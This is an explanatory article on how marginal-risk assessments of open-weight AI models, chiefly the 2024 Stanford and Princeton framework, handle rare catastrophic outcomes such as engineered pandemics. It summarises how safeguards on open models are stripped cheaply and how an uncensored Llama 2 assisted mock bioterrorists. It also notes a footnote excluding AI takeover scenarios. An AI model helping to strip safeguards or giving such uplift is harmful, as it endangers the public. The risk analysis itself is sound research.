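# How marginal-risk assessments of open foundation models handle low-probability catastrophic outcomes

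## What is a marginal-risk assessment of an open-weight model?

A marginal-risk assessment of an open-weight model estimates how much danger publishing the model's weights adds, beyond the danger that exists anyway. These dangers are mostly forms of misuse, ranging from telephone fraud and faked sexual images to attacks with biological weapons. A team led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton set out a framework for such assessments in 2024, and the idea has since become central to the argument over whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models.

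### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A foundation model is an AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training, the process of adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good, is long and expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which contains the Stanford and Princeton framework, estimates that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at February 2024 rental prices. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger successor, fit on a USB stick.

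The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). An open-weight model, which Kapoor and colleagues call an open foundation model, is one whose weights anyone can download and run without asking. As an intermediate option, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it a little further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. "Open source" is a stricter term that implies a permissive licence and, on many definitions, access to the training code and data. Most downloadable models do not qualify. The licence makes little difference to misuse, because criminals can ignore it.

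A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and the weights leaked a week later (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*). A developer also cannot reliably repair a model after release, because someone who wants to exploit a flaw can keep the old version when a corrected one is published.

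Monitoring also fails once people run a model on their own hardware, because the developer can no longer inspect requests or suspend accounts, as the provider of a closed model can. Users can also remove the safeguards, meaning the filters and the training that make a model refuse harmful requests. Deleting a single line of code disables the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, according to Seger and colleagues. Retraining a language model so that it stops refusing takes only a little more work. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of one uncensored version of Llama 2 at $200. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models through prompting, and fine-tuning through an API can have the same effect, so a comparison between open and closed release has to consider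 how well the closed safeguards work in practice.

### Compared with what?

Risk, as risk managers use the word, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The absolute risk is the total that exists once the release has happened, whatever its source. The marginal risk is what the release adds relative to a stated baseline, which is simply the situation chosen for comparison:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

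The difficult part of calculating marginal risk is choosing the baseline to subtract. Suppose a village would have one burn injury a year with no fireworks on sale, nine with one fireworks shop, and ten with two (the numbers are invented). When the second shop opens, the village has ten injuries a year whichever baseline is used, but the increase is nine if the baseline is a village without fireworks and one if it is the village with the first shop. The new shopkeeper will prefer the second baseline, with some justification, because closing the new shop would prevent only one injury.

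The baseline for an AI model might be web search, closed models that anyone can pay to use, or the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies. They also allow hypothetical baselines, such as the same model behind an API. In their biology example, one researcher observes that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another observes that the same information is already on the internet. Both are right, but they will keep disagreeing about the danger until they agree on a baseline. The assessment can change just as much depending on whether the baseline is pre-AI, meaning a world without modern AI systems, or post-AI, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

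Uplift is narrower than marginal risk. It is the improvement in a person's success at a task when they have the model rather than the baseline tools. Experimenters measure it by setting two groups the same task and giving only one of them the model. In early studies, participants with internet access alone found information related to biological weapons at about the same rate as participants who also had a chatbot from 2023. Marginal risk also depends on how many people would attempt the harm and what defences they would face.

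An assessment also needs a threat model, which states who would cause the harm, with what resources and by what route. "A lone fraudster who clones a voice from a recording and phones the victim's relatives for money" is a usable start, while "cybercrime" is too vague. Without this detail, nobody can choose a sensible baseline, because a state-backed team already has tools that a lone hacker lacks, and the same model may help one a great deal and the other not at all.

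### From the warnings of 2023 to the reports of 2025 and 2026

Marginal risk became prominent partly in response to warnings about publishing the weights of highly capable models. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights, and other companies and research groups were publishing large models too. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had served software well and had so far done more good than harm in AI. But they argued that some highly capable models, likely to appear soon, would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They were concerned with extreme harms, for which they cited an earlier threshold of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They did not claim that the models of 2023 could cause such harm, but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

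Gopal and colleagues asked 17 participants to pose as terrorists and openly seek help obtaining a pandemic virus from two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one without. The version with safeguards almost always refused, while the other nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had everything needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were at release.

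The design provides incomplete evidence of marginal risk because the researchers reported no group that worked with web search alone. Participants could search the web alongside both models, so the experiment shows the effect of removing the safeguards but not what the model adds beyond web search. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and said they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They argued that people ask chatbots for things they could have looked up because it is easier, and that ease affects what people attempt. This is a plausible claim about uplift, but the hackathon did not measure uplift over the web.

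The February 2024 framework by Kapoor and colleagues addressed this kind of gap by proposing six steps for any analysis of misuse. They found that most earlier studies did not clearly assess marginal risk, but added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. The idea had reached government by July, when the NTIA, the US Department of Commerce agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them (NTIA, 2024). A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), links that conclusion to a "marginal risk analysis" that considered the risks specific to open weights and set aside the risks of AI in general.

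The strongest endorsement came in January 2025 from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had 96 contributing experts. The report stated that a "high-level consensus" had emerged since May 2024 that the risks of greater openness should be evaluated in terms of marginal risk. Seger was in the writing group, which is some sign that the consensus included people who had disagreed in 2023. But Kapoor and Bommasani, two of the framework's lead researchers, were also in the group, so the statement is not an independent assessment of their work.

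The experts agreed on marginal risk as the measure, but not on how much of it open models pose. In the same chapter, they noted that most current research did not evaluate it. They did see evidence that the chatbots of 2023 added little biological risk, but that non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material increased significantly after the release of open image generators. They also said that a company or regulator must first set a level of risk it will tolerate, because otherwise a long series of slight increases could end in the release of something unacceptably dangerous.

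The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) endorses marginal-risk assessment less strongly than the previous edition did. It calls the assessment "one approach" and describes it as complex in practice, and its chapter on open-weight models contains no claim of consensus. The chapter's key points now include the warning that small increases in risk can add up. The report gives no reason for the change, which may reflect only a different editor's caution. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools. Meanwhile, the 2026 edition puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

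### Marginal does not mean typical

The word "marginal" describes what an assessor compares a risk with, and does not mean "small" or "ordinary". Which outcomes the assessor counts is a separate choice. An assessor who counts only typical harm, meaning what happens in an ordinary year, leaves out rare catastrophes. These are outcomes with a low yearly probability and very large losses, such as an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

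Suppose the houses in the fireworks village have thatched roofs. People burn their fingers every year, and once in a few centuries a rocket lands on a roof and the whole street burns down. An inspector can count only the burned fingers or include the fire as well, and she can compare either count with either baseline. If she asks how much the second shop raises the yearly chance of such a fire, she is doing a marginal assessment, even though she is not measuring typical harm.

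AI developers had applied marginal comparisons to catastrophic risks before the 2024 framework appeared. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that sorts models into safety levels. Under its definition of the third level, which Seger and colleagues quote, a model can reach that level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a baseline without language models.

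Tse and colleagues also list worst-case analysis and marginal analysis among the tests a developer should run before release. In one of their examples, which fits both categories, researchers fine-tuned open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse, then compared the results with other open and closed models. "Worst case" here means the most capability a skilled attacker could extract from the weights, not the largest number of deaths that could follow, so such a test is not yet an estimate of a rare catastrophe. Still, comparing against other models did not limit the researchers to everyday harms.

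The two choices are independent in principle but may not be in practice. An assessor who asks for evidence of added harm will find plenty about frauds and faked images, which happen daily, and very little about an epidemic that has never happened. A method that is neutral between frequent and rare outcomes could therefore favour the frequent ones because they leave more data. Whether this happens, and how far it distorts decisions about releasing weights, depends on what the 2024 framework requires of an assessor and how developers have since applied the idea.

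## What does the 2024 Stanford and Princeton framework ask, and what does it leave out?

An assessor can complete all six steps of the framework without stating how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it would kill, though the steps do not exclude catastrophes. Kapoor and colleagues adapted the steps from the threat modelling that computer-security engineers do before deciding what to protect. Each assessment covers one kind of misuse, so voice-cloning scams and biological weapons need separate assessments.

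### The six steps

In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster sends an email tailored to one recipient, hoping they will click on a malicious link. The assessor starts with threat identification, in which she writes down the threat model. The attackers might be unskilled criminals who plan the fraud themselves and use a language model to write the emails.

The next step is to describe the existing risk, which is how much spear phishing there would be without open models and how much it harms society. The step after that is to describe the existing defences. Email providers scan messages and their senders' traffic, and operating systems warn users about malware. For other harms, the main defence may be a law.

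She then turns to the evidence of marginal risk and asks what open models change. Kapoor and colleagues give several possible answers. An open model may only duplicate a risk that the web already poses. It may add a danger that existing defences already handle, since a spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. It may make something new possible, such as fine-tuning an image generator to produce sexual pictures of a particular person. Or it may overwhelm a defence that used to be adequate, as when there are more AI-generated images of child abuse than the police can handle.

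The framework's step on evidence of marginal risk sets a fairly high bar. When Kapoor and colleagues announced the framework online, a reader asked why a study showing that language models help to scale up spear phishing had received no credit for this step. The researchers replied that the study had not shown that the emails got past existing defences, or that open models were worse than closed ones. They argued that a closed model cannot easily refuse to write such emails, because the text itself is harmless and the malicious part is a link or attachment that the model never processes. The reader answered that a company running a closed service can see a user's account and all of that user's requests, so it has a better chance of noticing a campaign. That seems right, but the study had not addressed how often companies do notice.

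In the ease of defence step, the assessor considers how people will respond to the new risk. AI may help them, for example by detecting disinformation or by improving fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail. In the final step, uncertainty and assumptions, she records what her analysis assumes about how fast models will improve, how quickly criminals will adapt and whether new defences will work.

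*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework defines the steps towards an evaluation but sets no exact criteria for one. Two assessors can therefore complete every step and reach opposite conclusions. They should at least be able to identify the step on which they disagree, which was much of what Kapoor and colleagues wanted.

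### Seven studies, one of them complete

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven harms and rated its treatment of each step as clear, partial or absent. They chose the 2023 report by Seger and colleagues for cyberattacks, and the experiment by Gopal and colleagues in which participants posed as terrorists for the biological harm.

| Harm studied | Threat identification | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty and assumptions |
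|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Cyberattacks | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Disinformation | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Biological weapons | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
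| Sexual images made without consent | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

Six of the seven studies fell short in at least one respect. Kapoor and colleagues did not take this to mean that the six were wrong, only that none of them shows on its own that open models have increased the risk to society. They had required each study to discuss openness but not to compare open models with anything, so some of the gaps concern questions that a study never set out to answer. They were more critical in their announcement, published the same day, where they called the biological study "a cautionary tale" about leaving out the comparison.

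The only study rated complete, by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, dealt with computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, a harm that was already happening on forums where researchers could count the images. Less than 1% of the abuse material on those forums was photorealistic and computer-generated. The study found that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and that users had disabled the model's watermarking. It also described the burden on moderators and police, who have to search through increasingly lifelike fakes for real children in danger.

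Even there, the rating relied less on numbers than it might suggest. Kapoor and colleagues accepted a count of generated images as a measure of the risk absent open models, although it isn't really one if most of those images came from an open model. They also gave Thiel and colleagues the full mark for evidence of marginal risk based on the link to Stable Diffusion and a list of specific concerns, without requiring an estimate of how much abuse the model had added.

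The biological study, which dealt with by far the most destructive harm, omitted four of the six steps, more than any other study. Kapoor and colleagues objected that it did not compare the model with the web or explain how a lone attacker would proceed without a model. It did not mention controls on buying raw materials or on benchtop DNA synthesisers, which make genetic material to order. It proposed legal liability and insurance as remedies but offered no evidence that they would work against a well-resourced attacker.

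These criticisms are mostly fair, and the researchers could have addressed most of them without data from an actual pandemic. The low score is therefore only weak evidence that the framework is biased against rare catastrophes, and one study per harm is too small a sample to show such a bias. The marginal-risk column raises a harder problem, because researchers can't count epidemics caused by chatbots, and people disagree about what should count as evidence instead.

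### Two verdicts from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues also made two assessments, which they called preliminary. One covers the automated search for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. The other covers sexual images of real people altered or generated without their consent.

Long before language models, attackers were automating the search for vulnerabilities with fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether someone can break into a system. Attackers also start with an advantage, because they need to find only one flaw while defenders have to fix all of them. But defenders can run the same tools, add several layers of protection, and pay outsiders who report flaws.

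For the framework's evidence step, the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws in software. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. A closed model might not be much safer, because an attacker and the programmer who wrote the code can make the same request to find its flaws. When the researchers gave code from a recent security vulnerability to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, both spotted the problem.

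Language models were also already helping defenders by extending the coverage of a popular fuzzer and explaining what suspicious programs do. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that defenders would invest in using them, and that the balance would not shift sharply towards attackers as models improved. The arrival of far more capable models has since tested all three assumptions.

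People had also been making fake sexual images with Photoshop for years before open image generators existed, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with simpler machine-learning methods. Open generators made this easier for amateurs, because once somebody has fine-tuned a model to depict a particular person and shared it, others need little skill to produce pictures of that person. The developer of a closed generator can enforce limits on such requests, but users of an open one can easily get round them. The researchers could cite several real incidents with identifiable victims.

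Defence also looked difficult. Many of these generators run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Platforms can remove the pictures and the models built to make them, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates takedowns, but users can move to smaller or encrypted services. Legislators had proposed penalties, but their effect was still unknown. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

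The framework deserves credit for reaching different conclusions in the two cases. Its designers are broadly sympathetic to open models, yet their method did not always produce a reassuring answer. The image generators gave people a new ability that the available defences could not contain, whereas Llama 2 and ChatGPT performed alike on the code. This difference, rather than the number of incidents, accounts for the different conclusions.

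Still, each verdict is a single word with no defined scale. The vulnerability assessment includes state-backed attackers, but it does not distinguish an intrusion that takes a shop's website offline from one that shuts down a power grid. "Low" could accurately describe how much open models add to the number of ordinary break-ins but understate how much they add to the chance of the worst one, and readers could not tell from the assessment.

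### Where a rare catastrophe could enter

Suppose the inspector from the village with thatched roofs applies the six steps to the second fireworks shop. She identifies the threat as a rocket landing on a roof. The first shop already creates that risk, and the villagers defend against it with a water pump and a ban on launching rockets near houses. No rocket from the second shop has ever started a fire. Tiled roofs would help, and she notes her assumption that summers will not become drier. She has completed all six steps, but the village council still does not know whether she expects a fire once in twenty years or once in two thousand, or whether it would burn a shed or the whole street.

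In practice, Kapoor and colleagues did look for severity. On the project's website, they present the framework as a way to understand the "nature and severity" of the risks, and they marked down the studies of phishing, disinformation and voice cloning for saying too little about the damage to society. This gives some support to the argument that the word "risk" already includes probability and severity, so an assessor who describes the existing risk has to supply both.

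But Kapoor and colleagues looked for existing risk in harms that already occur, and an epidemic that nobody has yet caused with a chatbot has no current level of damage to measure. When they explained why the biological study lacked an account of existing risk, they asked how an attacker might proceed without AI, but not how many people would die or how often such an attack might succeed. None of the framework's six steps requires an estimate of the probability of each possible size of loss. The evidence step compares a world with open models to a world without them, but it does not specify what to compare. An assessor could satisfy it by comparing the number of incidents, the average damage or the yearly chance of the worst outcome.

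An assessor can include a rare catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, when identifying the threat. The biological study received a clear rating for describing how people without training might start a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to construct realistic threat models or to argue that a speculative one yields evidence that generalises. An unprecedented attack is therefore admissible, but whoever proposes it must make that extra argument. Naming a threat still gives it no weight in the result, and a pandemic and a phishing campaign each take up one assessment.

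An assessor can also address low-probability catastrophes under uncertainty and assumptions. She might write that she assumes no open model will soon be able to guide a novice through the laboratory work, and that her conclusion would not hold if this is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues clearly wanted this sort of statement. They faulted the biological study for not discussing whether someone could fine-tune existing models to give instructions for a *novel* pandemic, which would raise the marginal risk, or how much the internet could help attackers anyway, which would lower it.

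The assessor writes the statement of uncertainty last, after reaching a view on marginal risk, and the framework gives her no rule for revising that view in light of it. She can therefore rate a risk "low" whether she is sure of the rating or guessing. This hardly matters for phishing, since a mistake will soon show up in the fraud figures, but the chance that she is wrong may be most of the reason to worry about a pandemic. Four of the seven studies in the table omitted the statement altogether, including the only one about a pandemic.

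The paper's advice to governments raises the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues recommend funding research into the risks. If researchers reduce the uncertainty about a particular misuse and show that its marginal risk is significant, policymakers can then consider further measures, such as protecting the systems that attackers would target. This order is sensible for frequent harms. But researchers may not be able to reduce the uncertainty about a rare catastrophe until one happens, and by then the developer cannot take the weights back.

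Tse and colleagues argue that comparing a model with its baseline at release is not enough to determine how much harm could follow. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China trained to reason at length before answering. If users can get past its safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards again. They recommend that developers set explicit triggers for evaluating what has changed. The 2024 framework directs assessors to consider future capabilities but does not specify when to repeat the assessment.

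The framework treats an assessment without numbers as complete, even when a threat's importance depends almost entirely on how probable it is and how many people it would kill. An assessor could add a probability under "evidence of marginal risk" and a range under "uncertainty", but there is a reasonable case for not requiring either. Any probability given for an AI-assisted pandemic would be largely a guess, and a precise figure can make a guess look more reliable than it is. Attackers also change their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide, and threat modelling at least makes the assessor think about what attackers would do.

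### What the researchers said it could not do

The framework's designers did not present it as a general clearance for open models. One reader of the announcement took "marginal" to mean small, and objected that a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its chief financial officer would hardly agree that the risks were low. The researchers replied that "marginal" referred to the comparison, not the size of the risk, and agreed that people should assess risks proactively. In the announcement, Kapoor and colleagues had also warned against treating minimal marginal risk today as absolute proof that none will arise later.

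Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risks and does not count what society loses when a developer keeps the weights private. This limit applies to every harm but is especially troublesome for rare ones. Even an assessor with a reliable estimate of the added chance of a pandemic would get no help from the framework in weighing that risk against better medical software or a more competitive market.

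The framework also does not get people to cooperate, though an assessment can identify opportunities for them to do so. In the case of sexual images, the developers of open models would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where customised models circulate.

A footnote in the framework excludes what the researchers call "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems seize control from people and may threaten human survival. This fits their definition of marginal risk, which covers intentional misuse, because a takeover could happen without any human intending it. The definition would also exclude an accident in which a well-meaning user caused great damage. Excluding takeovers leaves out perhaps the largest possible loss, whatever probability an assessor would give it.

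The remaining limit concerns what Kapoor and colleagues call *unknown unknowns*, the risks that nobody has yet thought of. No checklist of threats could fully solve this problem, because someone has to think of a threat before listing it. The NTIA similarly argued in its report on open weights that testing cannot anticipate the many ways people might use a model after its release, and that openness tends to increase the number of new uses, both good and bad.

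Researchers have described the threat of an engineered pandemic at length, so it is not an unknown unknown, but they lack a reliable estimate of its probability. Kapoor and colleagues do not list dangers that are familiar but very unlikely and very destructive among the framework's limits, although they do say that other approaches to analysing risk will be needed. For now, an assessor who wants to account for these dangers properly has to supply her own estimates of their probabilities and death tolls.

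## Why can a measure of typical harm miss a rare catastrophe?

A catastrophe that happens once in five thousand years is absent from almost every year, so a measure of harm in an ordinary year will leave it out. An assessor who has a probability and a loss for every outcome can include it with a simple calculation. If she lacks those figures and relies on the record of past events instead, she may miss it.

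### Adding up the outcomes

The expected loss is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. A marginal assessment asks how much a release changes that sum:

$$\text{marginal expected loss} = \sum_i \left(p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}\right) L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss in outcome $i$, and the two $p_i$ are the probabilities of that outcome over the next year, with the release and under the baseline. If a release would make a disaster more severe rather than more likely, the assessor can still use the formula by listing the smaller and larger versions as separate outcomes. An outcome drops out of the formula only if the release does not change its probability, regardless of how severe or rare the outcome is. The marginal method therefore needs no change to include rare outcomes.

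In a hypothetical comparison, release A helps fraudsters commit 1,000 more frauds a year at $5,000 each, so its marginal expected loss is $5 million a year. Release B has no effect on fraud but raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.01% to 0.02%. That one-in-ten-thousand increase adds an expected loss of $100 million a year, twenty times the figure for A.

After ten years, investigators could count about 10,000 extra frauds from A. They would probably find nothing from B, because the chance of ten years without the disaster is $0.9998^{10}$, or about 99.8%. If the developer had kept B's weights private, the chance would have been about 99.9%. A decade without the disaster is almost equally likely either way, so it is hardly any evidence that the release was harmless. B's median yearly loss is zero, and the average of its recorded losses is almost certainly zero too. The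 $100 million appears only in an average over all possible years, including the few with the disaster.

Expected loss is only one reasonable summary. It treats one loss of $1 trillion as equal to a million separate losses of $1 million, although insurers and governments can absorb scattered losses much more easily. An assessor who gives extra weight to concentrated losses would put B even further ahead.

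Verbal ratings can hide the difference too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "extremely unlikely" for outcomes with a probability of up to 5%. Quiggin (2018) points out in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that most risks people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year, are extremely unlikely by that definition. The label would cover both B's disaster at 0.02% and one at 4%, which is two hundred times as probable.

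### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a disaster has the same probability $p$ every year. The chance of getting through $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record excludes a value of $p$ at 95% confidence if that value would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. For ten years, the highest value that survives is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

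Ten event-free years therefore exclude only yearly rates above about 26%. The same calculation gives the limits for other periods:

| Years without the disaster | Yearly rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | above about 63% |
| 10 | above about 26% |
| 100 | above about 3% |
| 1,000 | above about 0.3% |
| 15,000 | above about 0.02% |

The record since the LLaMA leak of early 2023 is closer to the first row than the second. To rule out the rate in the invented example would take about 15,000 years without a catastrophe, with no change in the models or the defences against them. But both change every few months, and a year without a catastrophe from a weak model is poor evidence about the risk from a stronger one.

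The 26% is an upper bound on the yearly risk, not an estimate of it. A short record is no reason for someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% to raise that figure. Other evidence can also lower the bound. If the police had uncovered fifty serious attempts and every one had failed at an early stage, that would be much stronger evidence about the risk than the absence of a disaster. But the calculation does show that the absence of a disaster so far is almost no evidence against a yearly risk of 0.01%.

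An assessor can underestimate the risk of catastrophe if she treats the observed frequency as the true one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a standard insurance model in which expected loss is the frequency of catastrophes times their average severity. The usual estimate of frequency is the number of events divided by the length of the record, and dividing that estimate by the length again gives its variance, a measure of its uncertainty. With no events, both are zero, so the formula gives an estimate of no risk with no uncertainty, even after a single year without a catastrophe. The average severity is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

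Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst loses by relying on observed events. She may still think of some unprecedented catastrophes by chance, and they call the probability that she does so $\pi$. If such catastrophes have a frequency $\lambda$ and an average severity $\xi$, her estimate falls short by

$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

For Release B, an analyst who never imagined the disaster would have $\pi = 0$ and would miss the whole $100 million. But this result depends on a comparison with someone else's estimates of imagined disasters, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no real event to check those estimates against. They also discuss forecasters so anxious that they exaggerate both the probability and the damage. So the formula gives the size of the omission only if $\lambda$ and $\xi$ are roughly right.

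### When a few extremes supply most of the average

The invented disaster had one fixed size, but real disasters vary, some kinds so much that past averages are unreliable as well. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare extreme values supply much of its average. Deaths from epidemics are heavy-tailed because a single epidemic can kill more people than all the others in a century, whereas no single fall from a ladder can double the yearly total of deaths from such falls.

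*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) compiles death tolls for 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the early months of COVID-19, leaving out any that killed fewer than about 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, more than sixty times as high. The median accurately describes a typical epidemic, but it would badly underestimate the number of deaths to expect from the next one.

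The extreme end of such data often follows a power law, in which the probability of a loss of at least $x$ falls in proportion to a power of $x$:

$$P(X \ge x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, epidemics at least ten times as deadly are a hundred times as rare, so the largest ones add little to the average. If $\alpha$ is below 1, epidemics at least ten times as deadly are less than ten times as rare. Each tenfold increase in deaths then adds more to the average than the one before, and the average is infinite unless the number of deaths has a limit. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a value equivalent to an $\alpha$ of about 0.62, which makes epidemics at least ten times as deadly only about four times as rare.

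They also checked how the largest epidemic's share of the total changed as they added epidemics to the sample. If the mean is finite, this share should eventually shrink towards zero, but in their data it did not.

An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, however, so Cirillo and Taleb call the infinite mean only apparent. They capped their model at the 2020 world population, about 7.7 billion. The adjusted mean was about 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million in the raw data. Even an average over 2,500 years of recorded epidemics was probably too low, because the record does not include the worst epidemics that the same process could produce.

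Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and disputed the power law. He found that the data fitted a log-normal distribution about as well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the mean is always finite. Artificial epidemics that he generated from his log-normal curve showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean, including that the largest epidemic's share did not shrink. With 72 observations, that test cannot distinguish the two kinds of distribution. A power law did describe the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, but the estimate of $\alpha$ kept rising as he raised the cut-off, so no single value fits.

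Corral's objection seems strong. The original estimate was imprecise, only a little over one standard error from a value that would give a finite mean. But his alternative does not make the typical epidemic a better guide. His fitted parameters give a median of about 73,000 deaths and a mean of about 25 million, a wider gap than in the raw data. The dispute is over whether the mean is infinite or finite but dominated by extremes, and reporting the median would mislead readers in either case.

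The average is also less reliable than it looks in the expected-loss formula. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, advises against basing decisions about pandemics on an expected average or any other single figure, because nearly all the information lies in the extremes. An assessor can account for this and still use the formula by trying several values for the worst losses and reporting how much the result changes.

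### Weitzman and Nordhaus on infinite losses

Economists had a similar argument about climate change, in which the infinite value came from the assessor's ignorance. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) imagined an assessor estimating how badly warming might reduce people's consumption over the next two centuries. If she knew the exact spread of outcomes around their average, she could use an ordinary bell curve, on which the probability of more extreme outcomes quickly becomes negligible. But she has to infer the spread from a limited number of observations, so she must allow for it being larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a heavy-tailed one. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes it, because extreme events are by definition rarely observed.

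Weitzman then assumed, as economists often do, that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach destitution. On the heavy-tailed curve, this value rises faster than the probability of destitution falls. People today should then be willing to give up an infinite amount to guarantee one extra unit of future consumption. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

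Anyone can remove the infinity by assuming that consumption never falls below some floor. Weitzman thought the real problem was that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the floor. He linked the floor to how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own collapse. If that value is a hundred times yearly consumption per person, his formula puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption, and if it is a thousand times, at 0.1%. Nobody knows whether either figure is right, and an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes as too speculative is in effect assuming a much higher floor without defending it.

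Weitzman's theorem does not apply when the assessor already knows that total losses are limited. Fraud against bank customers is probably such a case, because criminals cannot steal more than the accounts contain. Deaths from an engineered epidemic are also limited, by the number of people alive. That limit makes the expected number of deaths finite, but it is too high to be much help. The theorem's infinite result comes from multiplying probabilities by a value that rises without limit, so it does not follow from a count of deaths or dollars.

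The economist William Nordhaus accepted that extreme events could matter a great deal but thought the conditions of Weitzman's theorem were unusual. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) applies Weitzman's assumption about destitution to an asteroid that might destroy civilisation and that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under that assumption, they would have to pay no matter how small the chance of a collision was, even if it were one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies do not behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should.

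He also showed that, in his simplified version, a heavy tail makes the expected value infinite only when people's aversion to risk is large compared with how quickly extreme losses become rarer. He tested this condition using figures on falling output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of the worst falls came from wars and swings in commodity prices. Extreme losses became rarer fast enough that an infinite expected value would require a risk aversion of at least 4 on the usual scale, more than economists normally observe. But his evidence is open to Weitzman's own objection. Six decades of national disasters include no worldwide collapse, so they provide little evidence of how likely one is.

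Nordhaus's distinction between strong and weak dominance by extreme events is probably more useful for AI. He described planners deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. They begin with earthquakes that have at least a 1% annual chance, then allow for ones with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. If the safe distance keeps growing without ever settling, the extremes dominate strongly, and the planners have no best policy. If it eventually settles, the dominance is weak, and the planners must still consider very rare earthquakes but can stop at some point. An assessor could do the same with an open-weight model by adding ever rarer and larger disasters to the sum until the answer stops changing.

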